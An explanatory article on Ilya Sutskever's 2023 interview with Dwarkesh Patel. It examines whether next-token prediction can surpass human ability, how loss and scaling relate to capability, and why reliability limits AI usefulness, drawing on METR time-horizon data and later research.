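# Ilya Sutskever's 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on next-token prediction and alignment

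## The March 2023 interview and the ideas it assumes

On 27 March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a 47-minute interview with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever argued that a large language model trained only to predict human text could outperform the people who wrote it. He said he did not expect AI to disappoint, but that if it did, the most likely reason would be unreliable answers. He also warned against underestimating how hard it will be to align models smarter than people, which means making their aims and behaviour match what their developers or users intend.

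Patel recorded the interview at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco for his show, then called *The Lunar Society*. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than two weeks before the episode came out. Patel gives no recording date, and neither man mentions GPT-4 by name, so they may have spoken before the launch. Sutskever discussed the new model at length with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They recorded that talk the day after the release, according to Nvidia's *AI Opener*, and the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) is dated 15 March.

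Sutskever was already one of the best-known researchers in the field. The host of Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) recounts that he was born in Russia, grew up in Israel from the age of five, and took his degrees at the University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton was his adviser. He co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks). He then worked at Google and left in 2015 to help found OpenAI. In November 2023, eight months after the interview, he took part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Outsiders still knew little about the company when *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) appeared. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes'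 *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

The episode was originally listed on Apple Podcasts as *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, with a subtitle naming seven topics: building AGI, alignment, future models, spies, Microsoft, Taiwan and enlightenment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level ability. Sutskever called the term ambiguous.) The subtitle didn't mention next-token prediction. The Dwarkesh Podcast listing is now titled "Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence", and so promotes the episode with one exchange from the first quarter of the conversation.

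### The vocabulary

Patel and Sutskever rarely stop to explain their terms. Most of them belong to a single training procedure.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training text of trillions. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, starts with a network whose weights, its adjustable numbers, are random. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to change each weight so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. The developers repeat this across the whole body of text.

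The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no further training as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions of the same sort, since people's documents contain both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

A month after the Patel interview, Sutskever gave a practical reason at Stanford for training networks to predict the next word. He said that nobody has a clean definition of what it would mean for a network to understand something, but that its prediction error is easy to measure and reduce.

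The name for that error is loss. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes it as an average over a text of T tokens:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. Suppose the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/4 the second. The loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit on the first token and −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits on the second, for an average of 1.5 bits per token. Researchers also report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss. Here it is 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

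The number of bits is the fewest binary digits that someone with the model would need to store the text and recover it exactly, and practical coding methods come very close to that minimum. A better predictor is therefore also a better compressor. Jakub Pachocki, who now holds Sutskever's old post at OpenAI, treats "predictor" and "compressor" as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This equivalence explains why Sutskever speaks of "compressing" statistics when he means predicting text well.

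Many published figures use natural logarithms instead of base 2. In those units, the loss in the example is about 1.04, and the perplexity stays the same. Pachocki's post used the natural-log scale for OpenAI's models, tested on computer code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Losses are harder to compare when models use different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder guesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem for the later models on OpenAI's chart but says GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a tokenizer.

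A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as developers add computing power, data or model size. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and researchers estimate A and α from smaller training runs. If α were 0.05, to take a round number, ten times the computation would shrink the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent. The returns diminish, but they do so predictably, and that made it possible to plan very expensive training runs in advance.

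Patel asked Sutskever how seriously he took these laws. Sutskever said that a scaling law forecasts the accuracy of next-word prediction, and that connecting that accuracy to the ability to reason is "a whole separate challenge". He believed the two were linked but called the link complicated, and he thought other methods might produce more reasoning for the same effort. The OpenAI figures support his first point. The fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the correct token, on a geometric average, only about 8 per cent more probability than GPT-3.5 did. No one could have predicted from that what GPT-4 would be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who makes the same point about the whole chart, saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

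Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In his second conversation with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever explained that with the present method, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution, and the grade at the end is the training signal for every step.

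Tasks like writing a helpful reply often have no answer key to grade against. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that ChatGPT had just made famous, uses people's judgements instead. People judge a sample of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and this scoring model then grades the language model's further attempts. When Patel asked in 2023 when most of the data for reinforcement learning would come from AI, Sutskever said that it already did, because people trained the scoring model and AI generated the rest of the data. He imagined human teachers eventually doing 1 per cent of the work, but he did not want their share to reach zero.

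### Spies, Microsoft and Taiwan

Spying was one of several topics in the original title that got only a few sentences each. Patel asked whether foreign governments might steal OpenAI's weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run and retrain the model without its maker's permission. Sutskever said that the threat could not be discounted and would be a problem for everyone building such systems. Asked how OpenAI prevented a leak, he credited "really good security people". Patel then asked how many employees could log in to the machine that held the weights. Sutskever gave no number and said that he was not worried about a leak. Listeners cannot check whether that confidence was justified, and it seems inconsistent with his first answer.

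Sutskever said he would not be surprised if some governments or criminals were already using language models, perhaps open-source ones, for propaganda or fraud. He thought OpenAI could track such use on a large scale, but that this would take "special operations", which he did not describe.

OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Sutskever called the experience "fantastic". Microsoft was also an investor in OpenAI, so his praise is weak evidence of Azure's quality. Patel suggested that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, might give it an advantage over companies that relied on graphics processors (GPUs). Sutskever replied that the two were nearly the same. Either chip can carry out several hundred operations in the time it takes to move one number from memory to the processor, so both must handle data in large batches to avoid sitting idle. He said the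 cost per operation and the cost of the whole system are what matter. He first guessed that TPUs might be a little cheaper, then said he did not know, then said they were probably more expensive because Google made fewer of them.

Taiwan came up because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Patel asked what would happen to AI if something like a tsunami struck the island. Sutskever said it would be a significant setback and no one would be able to get more computing power for a few years, but he expected supply to recover elsewhere. He thought Intel could produce something like a GPU from four years earlier, though he immediately added that he might be wrong. Factories outside Taiwan were not as good, he said, but one could "still go very far with them". He treated the loss as a matter of cost and delay. That is reasonable over a decade, but a few years without new chips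 would be a long time for a company whose method was to train ever larger models. The question was also limited to a natural disaster, and neither man discussed a war over the island, which might cause far worse problems than a chip shortage.

### Enlightenment and becoming "part AI"

The last word of the old subtitle refers to Sutskever's answer about life after AGI. Patel asked whether he would be content in what amounted to an AI retirement home. Sutskever said that where people would then find meaning was a tricky question, and suggested that AI could help with it. He said people might become "more enlightened" because talking with an AGI would help them see the world more correctly and become better on the inside. He compared this to talking to the best meditation teacher in history.

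He also expected the world to change so much that people would struggle to understand what was happening or how to contribute. He thought some would choose to become part AI to expand their minds and work on society's hardest problems, and he called the idea of doing so himself "very tempting."

When Patel pressed him on what he wanted the distant future to look like, Sutskever objected to the premise that anyone gets to decide. He said the world would keep changing after AGI, as it had before. He hoped that many descendants of human beings would live happy lives and solve their own problems. He said he would find it "very unexciting" if a government announced that the AGI had worked out how society should be run, and then ran it that way. He would much rather people stayed free to make their own mistakes, suffer the consequences and progress morally on their own, with the AGI as a kind of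 safety net.

This is more a hope than a plan, and its parts are in tension, because an AGI that makes people better on the inside has a good deal of influence over which mistakes they make. Sutskever did not say who would decide when the AGI should act as a safety net, or how to keep such a powerful system in such a modest role.

Sutskever returned to the idea of people becoming part AI in November 2025, with less enthusiasm. He considered a future in which everyone has a personal AI that earns money for them, argues for their political interests and sends them a short report. The person reads and approves the report but no longer takes part in their own affairs. Sutskever thought this was precarious. He again suggested that people could become part AI, through a much-improved brain implant, so that they would understand whatever the AI understood. The idea had tempted him in 2023 as a way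 to think better, but he now offered it as a way to keep people involved at all, and prefaced it with "I don't like this solution".

### A guarded guest

In much of the interview, Patel asked for specifics and Sutskever declined to give them. On retrieval, a technique in which a model looks things up in an outside store of text, Sutskever said "Seems promising". Patel asked whether that meant he saw it as a path forward, and Sutskever replied "It seems promising". He later described both training a whole system in one piece and connecting separate parts together as very promising. "Everything is promising," Patel observed. When Patel asked whether the remaining gains from better algorithms were large or small, Sutskever said there was only one way to find out.

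Some of Sutskever's short answers reflected commercial secrecy. He would not say where OpenAI might find text that it had not yet collected, and at Stanford the following month he refused to say what GPT-3 and GPT-4 had cost to train. Some of his hedging looks like real uncertainty, since he hedged in the same way about the year 3000, where OpenAI had no secrets to protect. His short answers are therefore poor evidence of what he believed, and his calling something "promising" should not count as a forecast.

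Sutskever gave longer answers when he thought a question rested on a wrong assumption. He spoke at some length about why OpenAI had given up robotics (it had too little data and could not get more without building many robots) and why data, chips and neural networks had all matured at around the same time. His fullest reply of this kind about how language models work came when Patel suggested that next-token prediction could never surpass human performance.

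## Can a model trained to predict human text outperform humans?

Patel's suggestion was a natural one. If training teaches a model to predict what people write, the best it can do would seem to be to write like a person. Sutskever agreed that it looks that way "on the surface", then argued that it might not be so. His reply, in the transcript that Patel published, is quick and conversational. Set out in order, it has four premises:

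1. To predict the next token well enough, which means reaching a very low loss, a model has to represent whatever produced the text.
2. What produced the text includes people, with their thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things.
3. A model that represents people well can extrapolate to a person abler than anyone in the data.
4. A prompt can call up that person's behaviour. Sutskever's example was "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?"

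Sutskever said the guess about an imaginary person should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", and only if the base network is "smart enough". A moment earlier he had told Patel that the current paradigm would go very far, but that AGI would probably not take this exact form. He expected the paradigm's successor to combine ideas the field already had.

Sutskever's argument depends heavily on the network being "smart enough," but he gave no way to tell in advance whether a network is. If a model fails to extrapolate, a defender can therefore always reply that it was not yet smart enough.

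People often confuse Sutskever's claim with two that are easier to defend: that predicting text is harder than writing it, and that a model can average out the mistakes of the people it learns from. Both are well supported, but neither implies that a model can reach an ability that nobody in its data had.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

In an April 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a model trained to predict human text could outperform humans. He credited Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that the text is a "shadow" of. "Shadow" is Yudkowsky's paraphrase. Sutskever did not use the word with Patel, and had called text a "projection" of the world in his talk with Jensen Huang.

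Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives a product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but the predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it. Factoring becomes extraordinarily hard as the primes get longer, while multiplying them stays easy. Ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it requires knowing how the experiment would turn out. Writers also spend hours on passages that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of calculation for each.

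The same reasoning applies to human error. A model that predicts exactly which mistakes a person will make must know that person very well, but it need not be prone to the same mistakes itself.

So the training task has no ceiling at human level. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed but questioned how much this tells us about any actual model. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, so that perfect play would require breaking the encryption. He argued that the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by a player who wins a third of the time, since that player hasn't broken the encryption. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, added that some human errors are close to random, and that a predictor with limited computing power would waste it on predicting them.

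People are poor at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, asked 60 participants to guess the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right about 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3 was right about half the time. In another experiment, the researchers estimated human perplexity by showing people two candidate tokens and asking how likely each was to be the real one. Even a small version of GPT-3 beat the participants on that measure.

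The participants had little practice, and nobody needs this skill in daily life. But the result still weakens the inference from better prediction to greater ability. The small GPT-3 model was already superhuman at the task it was trained on, yet it was much worse than an ordinary adult at arithmetic, planning or holding a consistent conversation. Loss counts every token equally, and most tokens are routine, so the few that depend on getting a hard question right barely affect the average.

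### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose many chess players face the same position, which has one best move. Each player finds it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random among six worse moves, so each of those is played 10 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and samples moves in proportion to their probability will play like the people it learned from and be right 40 per cent of the time. It would be right every time if it always chose the most likely move.

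Now suppose the position contains a trap. Forty per cent of players still find the best move, but 45 per cent make the same blunder. A model that always chooses the most likely move will be wrong every time in this position, which is worse than the average player. Averaging removes errors that people make independently, but not errors that many of them share.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small models on the move records of online chess games between players below a certain rating, without telling the models which moves were good. They then lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, which made the models choose their most likely moves more often. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played at about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass those players, which Zhang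 and colleagues attributed to a lack of diversity in its training games.

The experiment showed early on that a model trained only to predict the moves of a group of amateur chess players can outperform every one of them. But the improvement came from moves that many of those players had already found. The model was also only a few hundred rating points above the group, far below the best chess programs.

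### An abler person than any in the data

Sutskever's claim was stronger because his imaginary person has "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". That person's best ideas would therefore be ones nobody in the data had.

Sutskever's own example supports a more modest claim. He asked what a hypothetical person with "this characteristic and that characteristic" would do. A model may have been trained on the work of an immunologist and a statistician who never met, and it can answer as someone who has mastered both subjects. The data contains each skill but not the combination. Since no human has read so widely, this could make a model more useful than any single expert, but it would not by itself make the model better at immunology than every immunologist.

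To get that far, the model would have to learn how writing changes as its authors become more capable, and extend that trend beyond the most capable authors in its training data. This might work because documents often carry signs of their quality: a prize, a journal's name, a chess record that gives the winner before the moves. A model can learn what kind of text goes with each label, and a user can then ask for text with a label rarer or higher than any in the data.

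However, nothing in pretraining checks the answer, because the loss only compares the model's guesses with text that somebody wrote. If the model is wrong about how a person of unprecedented ability would write, no document exists to correct it. Existing text about such people is often misleading, since ordinary authors wrote it. A model asked to continue the words of the wisest person who ever lived may well produce what a novelist would have written for that person. This would even lower the loss, because novelists wrote the training text.

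Benzon's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) raises the related problem that the people in the data disagree, and no single super-person can hold the views of both astronomers and flat-earthers. This is the lesser of his objections, and a good predictor can handle it by tracking who is speaking. But somebody still has to choose which speakers to extrapolate from, and the data contain no reliable guide to who was right.

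### Does good prediction require understanding?

Benzon mainly objects to the first premise, Sutskever's claim that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality" that led to it. Benzon replies that this confuses the world with people's ideas about it. Writers perceive the world, think about it and put their thoughts into words, but the model receives only the words. He argues that the model may come to approximate how people think but has no access to what they were thinking about.

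Benzon is right that Sutskever slides from one to the other. His objection is weaker against the second premise, which concerns only people's minds, because he grants that text captures much of what is in them. He also overstates the separation. Weather logs, laboratory measurements and match results are text too, and the people who typed them mostly copied down what happened. His objection still holds for things that nobody observed or recorded, since a model can't learn about them from text and somebody has to run an experiment to find them out.

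*The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in The New Atlantis in 2024, takes a friendlier view of Sutskever's argument and quotes it to explain why companies spent so much on larger models. As early evidence for the argument, it describes a model that Alec Radford of OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model came to represent whether a review was happy or angry, although nobody had asked it to, because knowing the reviewer's mood made the next character easier to guess. The article also partly supports the sceptics. It notes that language models often present false information as fact, and takes this as a sign that the models' picture of the world is flawed or poorly connected to it.

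A mood is a simple thing to infer. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for something deeper. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. The researchers then gave it a little further training to state the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force simple to calculate:

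F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the wrong forces, though it should have picked up the new task easily if it had worked out this law in order to predict orbits. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its answers, they got expressions that looked nothing like Newton's and that differed between sets of solar systems. Their models of the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They tended to treat different positions as the same if those positions allowed the same legal next moves, which is all that predicting a legal next move requires.

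One answer is that the test was too easy to pass without learning physics. An orbit is very nearly an ellipse, and anyone who has found the ellipse can continue it without knowing about force, as Kepler did decades before Newton. Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that what the model learned depended heavily on details of its training. After they had it predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its inputs, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, so it couldn't fit a curve to the whole history, it came to represent Newtonian forces.

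These experiments count against the first premise as Sutskever worded it, because good prediction does not guarantee that a model has found the underlying cause. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so a model will represent the cause when no easier shortcut predicts as well. Human text is so varied that many shortcuts must fail on it, which supports Sutskever's case, but researchers have to check subject by subject whether a model still relies on one.

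Language models contain more than shortcuts. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that critics confuse the goal of training with what happens inside the trained system. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people doing sums are not thinking about reproduction. Alexander cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude counts the characters in a line using a spiral-shaped arrangement in six dimensions, and compares that count with the line's length by rotating the spiral. This is a calculation, which is very different from looking up which words tend to follow which. However, the task is very small, and the finding does not show how much of the world a model represents in this way.

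### What lower loss has bought

Sutskever had called the link between loss and reasoning complicated. OpenAI's figures from November 2026 made it possible to examine that link over several years.

Pachocki's view is close to Sutskever's. He writes that the other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large body of data. In his post, he links a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's code to the start of the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. The difference of 0.15 means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from roughly 40 to 47 per cent. If loss was what mattered, a rather small improvement in prediction separated a model that could pass exams from one that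 could do original research.

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss, yet users would not have confused the two. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

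That improvement was sudden. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If ability followed loss closely, it should have sped up at the same time, but two broad indexes of ability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that progress there can raise test scores while loss hardly moves. Techkoll also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said large-scale RL had brought big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

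The best attempt so far to separate the two influences is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). Ivanov measured the loss of the base models beneath 19 reasoning models with published weights, and compared it with each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base models, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in prediction, with an uncertainty range of about a third to three quarters. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on ordinary web text, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had tested its models only on code. The proportions may be different at the leading companies, whose base models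 outsiders cannot test.

These numbers bear out Sutskever's caution. Lower loss does go with greater ability, and it leaves out a great deal.

### Thinking out loud

In the same interview, Sutskever had pointed to much of what it leaves out. Patel said the models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning. Sutskever answered that they were bad at it only "when they are not allowed to think out loud", and quite good when they were. He expected large improvements from better base models and "dedicated training".

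Writing out intermediate steps helps because a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer a long sum immediately, all the work must fit into one step. If it writes down intermediate results, it gets another round of calculation with every token and can read back what it has already worked out. Researchers had published on this effect in 2022, before Sutskever's interview. But he named both elements of the approach OpenAI later used, at a time when many people took the models' poor mental arithmetic as evidence of a permanent barrier. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering.

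In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write, or *by* predicting it. If it does so by predicting, the model has learned the steps that people write down when they reason, and it gets the right answer for the same reason they do. Models that think out loud rely heavily on this. They don't need to have extrapolated to a superhuman mind, because they can take very many ordinary steps.

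Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined several measures of progress and found that ability began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. Developers were then using more RL, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more computing power on each answer, so the timing can't show which change was responsible. Another measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on such conditions.

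In 2023, reinforcement learning had done much less to improve models' abilities. The New Atlantis notes that GPT-4's base model scored 90 per cent on a college-level economics exam, while the version trained with human feedback scored 77. Across a wide range of tests, the two were about equal. GPT-4 is therefore a fairly clean example of what pretraining alone could do at the time. It excelled at exams but did not do research that experts couldn't.

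### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI has since done such research. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the major open problems in topology, by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that Lean, a proof-checking language, confirmed the main result. Specialists had worked on both questions for decades. In these parts of mathematics, models that began by learning to predict text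 now outperform the best human experts.

But Patel had asked about next-token prediction, and these systems had also been trained with RL. In mathematics, RL can reward a model for being correct, whereas pretraining only teaches it to predict what people would have said. A checker can tell whether an answer or a proof is correct even if no human has ever written anything like it. In the board game Go, where the check is whether the program wins, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used RL to build a program that outplayed the best humans.

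Pretraining still has to supply the starting point, because RL can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally. Base models may sometimes extrapolate beyond the people who wrote their training text, as Sutskever thought, with RL reinforcing the correct attempts, or they may only recombine known methods, with RL and long reasoning accounting for the rest of the performance. The proofs are compatible with either explanation. To test which is right, a laboratory would have to give the same problems to a base model with no RL training and let it reason at length. The model's training text would also have to exclude reasoning written by earlier AI systems, which may be hard now that so much of the web contains it.

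## Reliability, time to AGI and the 2025 "age of research" interview

An AI system that solves a hard problem once may still fail at a similar one. Sutskever was answering a hypothetical question when he remarked on this weakness in 2023, though the remark is easy to mistake for a forecast.

### The 2023 answers

Patel asked how long AI would be very valuable, on the scale of aeroplanes, without yet being AGI. Sutskever expected "a good multi-year window" in which the value would grow exponentially, though in hindsight the window might feel like only a year or two because the last years would dwarf the earlier ones. When Patel asked how long a start-up had before AGI could do everything it did, Sutskever would not give a number. He said optimistic people working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take.

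Sutskever used self-driving cars as a comparison to keep himself grounded. He said a Tesla looked as if it could do everything but clearly had a long way to go on reliability, and that language models might be in a similar place. The comparison suits some uses better than others. A car that handles 99 junctions out of 100 still needs a driver, because a mistake at the hundredth could kill someone. Emails drafted by a model are useful even if one in 100 contains a mistake, since the sender can read them first.

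Patel then asked what share of GDP would come from AI by 2030. Sutskever could imagine a huge share or a disappointingly small one. Patel asked him to explain why it might turn out small. Sutskever said twice that he did not think this would happen, but if it did, he would blame reliability, because people would still have to "double-check everything". When Patel suggested that such models would be technologically mature but unreliable, Sutskever replied that an unreliable technology is not mature.

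His example of a lawyer shows how checking reduces the time a model saves. A client who pays $400 an hour for legal advice would pay a model the same, he said, if its advice were really reliable. But if a lawyer has to spend 50 minutes checking work that would have taken an hour to do, the model saves only ten minutes.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each goes right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is

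P = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, P is about 0.37. For a model to finish 99 per cent of such tasks, p must be about 0.9999, or one mistake in 10,000 steps, which means eliminating 99 of every 100 mistakes it now makes. A system can therefore look nearly finished in a demonstration when most of the work on reliability is still to come.

The formula is too pessimistic for a model that can check its own work. A coding agent (a model that uses tools and acts on its own) can run a program, see that it crashes and fix it. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and it finishes about 90 per cent of 100-step tasks. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Some mistakes are harder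 to repair, though. An agent that misunderstands the assignment may carry out every later step perfectly and still produce the wrong thing.

### What the measurements show

METR times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can run.

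Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The pseudonymous writer tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. If GPT-5 had made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, the formula above would put its 80 per cent horizon at about 44 minutes. But its failures were less random than that. According to METR, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks a model can handle could therefore rely on it quite heavily for those tasks, while a newcomer would have to check everything.

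In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) argue that an average success rate hides such differences. They also measure whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task, copes with small changes to the task, fails predictably and avoids severe errors. They find that reliability improved only slightly while models became much more capable.

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The first published estimate of its horizon at 80 per cent success was only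 1 hour 3 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Sutskever defined reliability as being able to trust a model's output, and even an 80 per cent success rate falls far short of that. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The constant-error formula gives a rough estimate of about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, or ten minutes for Opus 4.6. The true figure may be lower, since measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than the formula predicts.

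The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could more than double or halve a model's horizon, but the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, equal multiples of human time do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

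In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR also studied other kinds of work, including self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and agents do worse on messier work.

Figures from inside OpenAI suggest how much worse AI agents do on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For the best models of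 September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is partly artificial, because METR never measured the 26.7 hours and the companies' best models may not have been the best available. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could complete. However, these objections may not explain such a large difference.

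OpenAI had announced that month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the low success rates, because an agent may sometimes finish several days' work and still fail at one in five tasks that take 15 minutes, much like the Tesla in Sutskever's comparison.

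### Revenue without reliability

Models have earned a lot of money despite being unreliable. In 2023, Patel said OpenAI was projecting revenue of $1 billion for 2024, and asked how anyone could estimate that. Sutskever said the company could extrapolate from the growth of GPT-3, its image generator DALL-E and ChatGPT. When Patel objected that most exponentials don't last, Sutskever asked, "Would you bet against AI?" At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

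The disappointing 2030 that Patel imagined now looks very unlikely, but unreliability, the cause Sutskever suggested, may still be limiting AI revenue. Customers can buy a model's work when checking it takes less effort than doing it, as with code, which programmers can often test in seconds. Revenue figures leave out the work people still do themselves because they would have to check every line of a model's output.

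### The November 2025 interview

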